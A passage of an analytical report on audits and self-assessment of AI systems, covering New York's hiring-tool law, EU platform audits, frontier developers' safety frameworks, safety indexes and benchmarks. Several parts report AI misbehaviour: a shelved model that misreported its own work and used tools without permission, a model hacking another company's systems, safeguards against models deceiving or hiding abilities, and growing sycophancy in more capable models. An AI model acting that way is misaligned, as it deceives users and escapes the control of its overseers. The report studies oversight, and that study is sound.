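The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. Their firm, DCI, sells audits under this law, so it benefits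 if employers expect stricter enforcement, but its account agrees with DLA Piper's.

No court has confirmed the 17 potential violations, and the department might have had an answer to some of them. The comparison is still striking because both sets of officials were looking at the same documents. The department did not use its own written procedure for such reviews or its agreement with the city's technology office for expert help.

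The 32 companies also came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were probably among the most law-abiding in the city. The review therefore doesn't measure how common violations are among the thousands of employers that published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. The number may be low partly because complaints did not get through. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line by phone, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. But even if every call had gotten through, the department would probably not have received many complaints, since applicants who don't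 know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is a weak defence because it had hardly looked for any. Its lack of resources is a better defence. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, had told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

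The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

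### Changes in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and gave the department more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and mentions a new division for research and data analysis. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. With more funding, the department could find many more violations, but it would still have to establish how each employer uses its software before it could say that the law applied.

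The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The audit duty had not changed when Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described it in August.

Other states have borrowed from New York's law without requiring audits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the tools but not to have them audited, though a court hearing a discrimination case may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, but it does not require employers to measure that effect. New York's audit law does require employers to measure it, but lets them ignore the result. A law that both required audits and banned discriminatory effects would give employers a reason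 to care about the audit result. It would also give them a stronger reason to manipulate it, so the city would have to check the auditors more carefully.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. It requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates each one by name, which avoids New York's biggest problem. A platform that thinks it should be exempt has to say so openly, as Zalando and Amazon did when they challenged their designations in the EU's General Court. Both lost in 2025.

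Article 37 requires each platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at its own expense. The platform chooses the auditor, usually an accounting or consulting firm. Groves and colleagues noted that the consulting firms offering these audits were not doing any under the New York law in 2023. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result. It also bars auditors that sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous year, and no auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, a right that would have helped New York's auditors with reluctant software companies.

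These safeguards are stricter than New York's, but such rules are not enough by themselves. Gujarat also limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and its auditors still understated pollution. The Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the reforms that worked in Gujarat, such as random assignment and back-checks. It also does not create a body to license auditors, although the Commission can demand information from them.

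The auditor reaches one of three conclusions for each obligation. "Positive" means the auditor is reasonably sure the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmark the platform used. "Negative" means the platform did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative.

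Because of this last rule, a count of overall opinions is a poor measure of how well platforms behave. A platform with 40 obligations and a 95% chance of satisfying the auditor on each would have only about a 13% chance of avoiding a negative conclusion. A platform that missed one reporting deadline could get the same overall opinion as one that neglected nearly all its obligations. Conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Some of those in the first reports, published in late 2024, were negative, so auditors did sometimes find against the platforms that had chosen and paid them.

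A negative conclusion also requires the platform to respond, unlike a bad ratio in New York. Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, the platform must set out in a report what it will do about them, or explain why it will not follow them. It must publish this report with the audit, though it may remove confidential information.

The criteria are harder to fix. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has a searchable archive of its advertisements. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks, such as harm to children's wellbeing, and two careful auditors could easily disagree about what that means. The platform supplies the benchmarks for judging its own compliance, so the audit starts from the platform's interpretation of the law, although the auditor can criticise the benchmarks. New York's ratio, by contrast,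 is precise but captures only a small part of what can go wrong with a hiring tool.

The Commission also investigates platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. This was the first fine under the Act. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits came out. It did not need an auditor to find these problems, since two of them were visible to anyone who used the site or searched its archive.

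The audits are still needed because auditors have to cover every obligation on every designated platform, while the Commission investigates a few suspected breaches. The Commission picks cases where something already looks wrong, so comparing them with the audits can't show how often a positive conclusion is mistaken. Measuring that would require re-examining a random sample of positive conclusions.

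### The missing comparison group

Neither law was set up as an experiment. New York applied its audit requirement to all covered employers on the same day, and it has no central register of audits. Nobody collected impact ratios for the same tools before July 2023. If ratios improved from one year to the next, the tools might have become fairer, or employers with bad ratios might have stopped publishing. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those follow-ups reused data from the same period as the first audit.

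The law may have affected hiring without producing audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had begun to avoid the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. Recruiters reading applications by hand may be more biased, and no law requires audits of their decisions.

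Researchers could still run a better test with companies that hire for similar jobs in both New York City and New Jersey, where the city's law doesn't apply. They could compare whom these companies select in each place before and after the city starts to enforce the law seriously. The EU could run a similar test by requiring outside assessment for a random half of new hiring tools, leaving the rest to self-assessment, and testing all of them on the same applications. That would directly measure whether an outside examiner finds faults that the provider missed. New York's experience can't be used to measure this because the city never had a group of employers that audited themselves under the same rules.

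## What AI developers' own safety documents show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models have published assessments of their own safety for years. They began voluntarily, and several laws now require it. These documents are the best available evidence of how AI companies behave when they assess themselves.

A safety framework is a company's policy for handling dangerous models, ideally written before the company builds them. It lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, the level at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards the company will then apply. A model report, often called a system card, comes out with a new model and gives the test results. Companies also make shorter public commitments, often at a government's request.

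In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement, and applied the safeguards it associates with those ratings. OpenAI had chosen the categories, set the levels and decided which ones the model had reached.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law forbids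 materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The law doesn't say how safe a model has to be. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that it lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies say. The disclosures are also supposed to give lawmakers evidence for later rules. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but it concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

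An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that SB 53 was weaker by the time it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell describes how late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a false safety claim has less protection, which matters because an insider exposed DWS, the asset manager that overstated its green credentials.

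New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

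| Rules | Apply from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying duties from August 2026 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company these California and New York duties cover, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine for a large provider is at least 3%. Fines could add up if a developer committed several violations at once, but they alone are unlikely to worry the largest companies.

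The EU code of practice is for providers of general-purpose models, who have their own duties under the AI Act. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signing the code gives them a recognised way to show that they do. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to sending the AI Office a framework and a model report. They also commit to using outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The public may see only a summary of the framework and report, so European officials should learn more than readers of a Californian system card.

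A developer can easily produce a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published an example based mainly on the EU code's safety chapter, with placeholder sections for a developer to fill in (METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025)). METR doesn't present it as an ideal. An honest company with a small legal team could find it very useful, but a company that doesn't intend to change anything could also fill it in.

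### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on capabilities and risks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

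The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection, not that a company's weights are easy to steal. A company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping a thief, and companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments.

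Some scores were too generous. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such systems and got the points automatically. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

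The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their verdicts. Two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time, so 76% is decent but not impressive. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the vague wording of the companies' promises. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as breaking a promise of "advancing privacy".

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

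| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
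| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for "existential safety," which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

The experts also criticised some of the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

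Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI moved in this direction in April 2025, when it gave itself room to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A reasonable argument for such clauses is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on. But an outsider can no longer tell from a framework with this clause what the company will do, because that depends on rivals and on how the company judges them.

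The panel includes several well-known critics of the industry. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. A different panel might well have given different grades. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the seven experts disagreed.

### What a document score measures

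OpenAI came top in Wang and colleagues' exercise with 83% but got a C from the institute's panel, mainly because the two exercises measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had documented a step it had promised, while the panel judged whether the company's steps were good enough. A company could improve both results by publishing more, without making any model safer. Ten of the institute's 37 indicators are about sharing information.

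Publishing more still has some value, because critics can't check a test that a company never mentions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that the transparency of large AI models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. A score that rewards disclosure gives companies some reason to reverse the decline.

According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), though, the grades don't certify how safely any individual model performs in use, so buyers should not read them as product ratings. In July the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In August, California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and in September it served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing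 Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI may have assessed risks more thoroughly than its rivals, but a company can do that and still have a serious accident.

### Safety tests that measure ability

AI researchers have many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks meant to measure properties such as honesty or bias. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They used "safetywashing" more narrowly than usual, to mean presenting improvements in ability as progress in safety. Unlike most accusations of safety-washing, this kind can be investigated with a calculation.

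The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine each model's 12 scores into the single number that best captures how the models differ. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no consistent relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed.

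Two benchmarks related to honesty correlated with capability in opposite directions. TruthfulQA, which asks 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81%. A benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to give whatever answer the user seems to prefer, had a correlation of −67%, meaning that more capable models were generally more sycophantic. A developer that trains a larger model and does no safety work can therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score. It could accurately advertise the model as its "most truthful yet", even if the model is also more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

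Even two halves of one benchmark can correlate differently with capability. BBQ tests for social bias. In one half, the question leaves out the information needed to answer it, so guessing from a stereotype reveals bias. The correlation with capability was −37%. In the other half, the answer is in the text, so the model mostly needs to read carefully, and the correlation was 77%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second half as a measure of safety. The recruitment company could do the same with its ranking tool, and an employer would not know that the score mostly measured reading comprehension.

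About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. For someone choosing a product, the reason a model improved seems not to matter, because patients are safer if it gives fewer false medical answers, even if it does so only because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues are more concerned with which research should be called safety research, and they argue that effort should go into problems that won't shrink on their own as models grow. They also point out that a capable model can be safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. Models' scores on a benchmark that penalises knowledge useful for making biological weapons fell steeply as capability rose, with a correlation of −88%.

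Another objection is that researchers can avoid the problem by testing the same model with and without a safety technique. Ren and colleagues agree that this works in principle, but they doubt researchers would keep doing it once a benchmark became popular, because using a bigger model is a much easier way to raise the score.

The correlations are also imprecise. The researchers call a correlation below 40% low, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%, and models from the same family aren't really independent evidence. The difference between TruthfulQA and sycophancy is far too large for this to matter, but benchmarks near 40% could belong on either side of the threshold. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test with random answers would have one too.

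Some of the same researchers later built *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) to avoid this problem. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say otherwise. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. Developers have little reason to advertise such results, and Stanford HAI found that they rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

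SB 53 made companies' safety frameworks enforceable by the state of California, and the first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the claim and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

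OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches. At that level, its framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not seem to have put these in place. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical newsletter article, adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

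OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had stated this interpretation in the system card. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that this model lacked such autonomy.

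Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of how long an AI can work alone. OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

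As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it was. OpenAI also had no definitive test of autonomy, but it concluded that the model fell short of the autonomy threshold and so did not need the extra safeguards. That conclusion may have been correct, but OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and measured whether it applied.

In OpenAI's defence, it published the system card that critics used against it. A vaguer document would have been harder to attack, so enforcement could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, just as it could encourage vague advertising. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

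The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no official finding on the complaint seems to have followed. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover legal duties such as SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said that the older *Preparedness Framework* still guides its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. One reason it gave for having both is that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds of computing power.

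That is a sensible reason to have two documents. But having two could also make the more ambitious promises harder to enforce, because a complainant might first have to show that the law covers the document OpenAI violated. Ordinary law against deceiving the public would still apply to both.

On 15 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The attorney general's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. It also reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and a broader bill, thought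 it had been a mistake to settle for SB 53. The law defines critical incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so a model can break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it.

### A shelved model and a delayed training run

Self-assessment isn't only for show, because at least one company has acted on a bad result at its own expense. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using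 outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI had also announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" capability, meaning that it could attack well-defended computer systems without being told how, according to a news report reproduced by the office of U.S. Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI tightened its security, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when it would resume its largest training run of one kind. A company interested only in looking safe would have avoided such statements, because they are bad publicity.

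On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

These decisions are good evidence that safety staff at both companies can influence what gets built and sold, but weaker evidence that the published frameworks bind anyone. The faults Jain described were deception and overstepping instructions, neither of which is among the three abilities OpenAI rated in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. OpenAI seems to have applied a standard of its own that went beyond those ratings. Anthropic delayed its training run after it had weakened its written pledge to pause, so the delay seems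 to have been voluntary. A company that stops when it isn't obliged to may deserve more credit for its judgement, but customers can't rely on it doing so again under different leaders or stronger competition.

The shelved model was also probably a worse product. Customers will notice and complain if their AI agent lies about its work and uses tools without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It wouldn't have had that reason if the harm had fallen on people other than its customers, as when an unfair hiring tool harms job applicants.

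It is hard to judge how much the companies gave up by making these decisions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company may have lost only weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay may still cost Anthropic more in lost sales than this estimate suggests, and the company may use the time well.

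Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but not how badly it did on the tests, what score it needed, or whether OpenAI's staff use it internally. They also can't easily tell whether a training run at Anthropic is late because of safety work or because the computers weren't ready. The public hears about the releases that companies stop, but not about those that went ahead after a disappointing test, so two announced delays can't show how often a bad result changes a decision.

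A developer could make these decisions much easier to check by giving a regulator its pass marks before it runs the tests and letting an outside examiner see the scores. The regulator would then know about every model that failed, including any the developer released anyway. Illinois's auditors could ask for these records from 2028. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

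## What companies, auditors and certifiers report in surveys and interviews

Few companies have assessed an AI system under a law like the AI Act, but many have been preparing to. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, held 15 interviews about this work in September and October 2025, and a workshop with 15 participants. They spoke with campaign groups and companies such as SAP, BMW, the online bank N26 and the recruitment software maker Empion.

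The researchers chose participants for variety, not at random. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks. Interviews like these are good evidence of what obstacles a company faces and why it acts as it does. They can't show how many companies share a problem, and nobody tested whether any participant's product was safe.

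### Cost and uncertainty

Most interviewees welcomed the Act's aims but worried about the work of complying. The founder of a health technology start-up said a company like hers has to hire a regulatory officer on day one, along with its technical chief. N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with what German banking rules already require, so its staff would document the same things twice.

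Empion's head of research, Maria Zerhusen, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said her company already treated documentation as part of good engineering. But she thought compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies, and said the Act was about a thousand pages long. The official text has fewer than 150. She may have been counting the guidance around it, but interviews record how heavy a burden feels to the people interviewed.

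Much of the uncertainty came from missing standards. European committees were working on roughly 35, and companies estimated that following one takes at least a year, even with outside help. Standards usually cost €100 to €300 each, so buying all 35 would cost €3,500 to €10,500, which is little compared with a year of staff time. Hacker and colleagues want the standards to be free, which would help small firms slightly and also help outsiders check a provider's work.

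Some companies weren't sure they could legally test their systems for bias. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. An association of small technology firms told the researchers that this restriction might leave its members unable to prove their systems fair. The European Union's 2026 amendments now let providers use such data to detect and correct bias before the high-risk duties begin, if other data wouldn't suffice and they delete it afterwards.

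### What companies do while they wait

Zerhusen complained that companies that take the Act seriously spend heavily on it while others ignore it, because no authority is enforcing it. This is the problem Akerlof described, in which careful sellers bear a cost that buyers can't see. Companies could legally ignore the high-risk duties at the time because these had not yet taken effect. An engineering company described a more worrying calculation, which it had evidently come across but thought was the wrong approach. The reasoning is that a firm that has met some basic requirements can't be penalised too severely.

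Buyers trying to protect themselves can encourage safety-washing by asking vendors for promises they can't honestly make. Tiplu, a German medical software company, sells a tool that helps doctors write letters. Its head of compliance said that customers' tenders now ask for a statement that the product meets all legal requirements that may apply, "currently and in the future". Vendors can't have evidence that they will comply with rules that don't exist yet, but they may lose the contract if they refuse to sign.

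Customers also tended to assume that large, established providers were more compliant. They may be right on average, because large firms have legal departments, but a company's size is very weak evidence of whether a particular product complies.

### For and against self-assessment

SAP's representative gave three practical reasons for trusting manufacturers: the law can't foresee every use, manufacturers know their technology, and their business depends on its working reliably. The last reason is weaker for a hiring tool, because its mistakes mostly harm people other than the customer.

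Campaign groups worried that providers could use the unclear boundary of the high-risk category to opt out of it, and that the public would see too little of the paperwork to object. Companies whose products already go to a notified body objected more to a second examination than to examination by an outsider. They generally wanted the notified body to check the AI requirements in the same visit, and Tiplu suggested that its notified body extend its checklist.

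Hacker and colleagues proposed starting the high-risk duties in August 2027 and enforcing them a year later. They also proposed vouchers for conformity assessments, shared testing tools, regular consultation hours for small firms and, eventually, a separate law for workplace AI. But they rejected a general exemption for small companies, because a biased hiring system is just as discriminatory when its maker has fewer than 250 employees. They acknowledge that their proposals also draw on their own judgement and may differ from what the participants wanted. The EU later chose December 2027 as the start date for hiring tools, four months after the date they proposed, but without the extra year before enforcement.

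### Authorities that do not exist yet

Before a testing company can act as a notified body, a national "notifying authority" has to verify that it is competent and report it to the Commission and the other EU countries, according to *Notification* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The company has to apply in the country where it is established, so a German certifier can't apply in Denmark instead, even though Denmark set up its authority sooner.

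Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities. A week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had announced nothing, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, which collected official documents and press reports. French ministries and agencies reportedly could not agree on how to divide the powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still considering a bill, and Germany had just had an early election.

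Progress since then has been slow. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or one authority, and six had designated neither. Germany and France, where several large certifiers are based, were among the twelve.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the notified bodies designated under the AI Act. Tiplu's head of compliance said in autumn 2025 that there were none. There are probably still few or none for medical AI, because the notified bodies' association did not expect designation to begin before early 2027.

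### The certifiers' warning, and their interest in it

That association is Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices. Its members include large testing companies such as BSI and DEKRA (Team-NB, *Member list on August 4th, 2026*, 2026). In April 2025, Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) listed designating authorities and harmonised standards among the things needed before assessments could run smoothly. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that by October Team-NB was warning the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act.

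Team-NB gave two main reasons. Developers who don't know what the rules require send in incomplete applications, which take extra rounds of questions, and notified bodies have to hire expensive AI specialists. Team-NB suggested relying on the licences its members already hold under medical device law, and asked officials to consider compensating those members for their rising costs.

Both requests would benefit Team-NB's members. Relying on existing licences would save time, but it would favour established certifiers over new firms that may know more about AI. Other certifiers use the shortage to sell their services. In *EU AI Act Notified Bodies*, the testing company Nemko warns of a "compliance bottleneck" and urges companies to prepare early.

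Certifiers earn more when certification is compulsory, so their opinion that outside checks make products safer is weak evidence. Their warning about capacity is more credible because member states have missed deadlines and the start-up founder in the interviews, who would be paying the notified bodies, also described them as overworked.

### The remedies of 2026

The July 2026 amendments are meant to shorten licensing. A testing company that wants licences under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and go through one assessment. A company licensed under several product laws applies only once for an AI licence that covers all of them, and it can reuse documents from its earlier licences. The single application is available only if the product law also provides for it, so its value for medical devices depends on what happens to medical device law.

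The second remedy is temporary and lets bodies already licensed under certain product laws assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Their earlier licensing must have established that they are independent of the companies they examine and have enough competent staff, including some who understand the relevant kinds of AI. The staffing condition could exclude many bodies, since an authority that licensed a medical device examiner in 2020 may not have asked about its AI expertise. Bodies that use this power must apply for a full AI licence by 28 January 2028.

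| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The temporary power begins |
| Early 2027 | Team-NB's estimate of when full licensing could start |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for biometric systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for bodies using the temporary power to apply for a full licence |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The temporary power is due to run out about six months before the duties for these products begin. It can still help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but those that wait until 2028 will need a fully licensed body. Team-NB's reaction to the political deal on the amendments, *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, predicted bottlenecks towards the end of the period, noting that less than two years would remain both to license the bodies and to assess the products.

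Biometric systems may be in a worse position, because they have an earlier deadline and the temporary power doesn't cover them unless they are part of a regulated product. If the standards that would allow self-assessment are also late, a company with a new face-recognition product could be legally required to use an examiner when none exists. Hiring tools avoid this problem because their providers assess themselves.

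### What AI auditors say about their work

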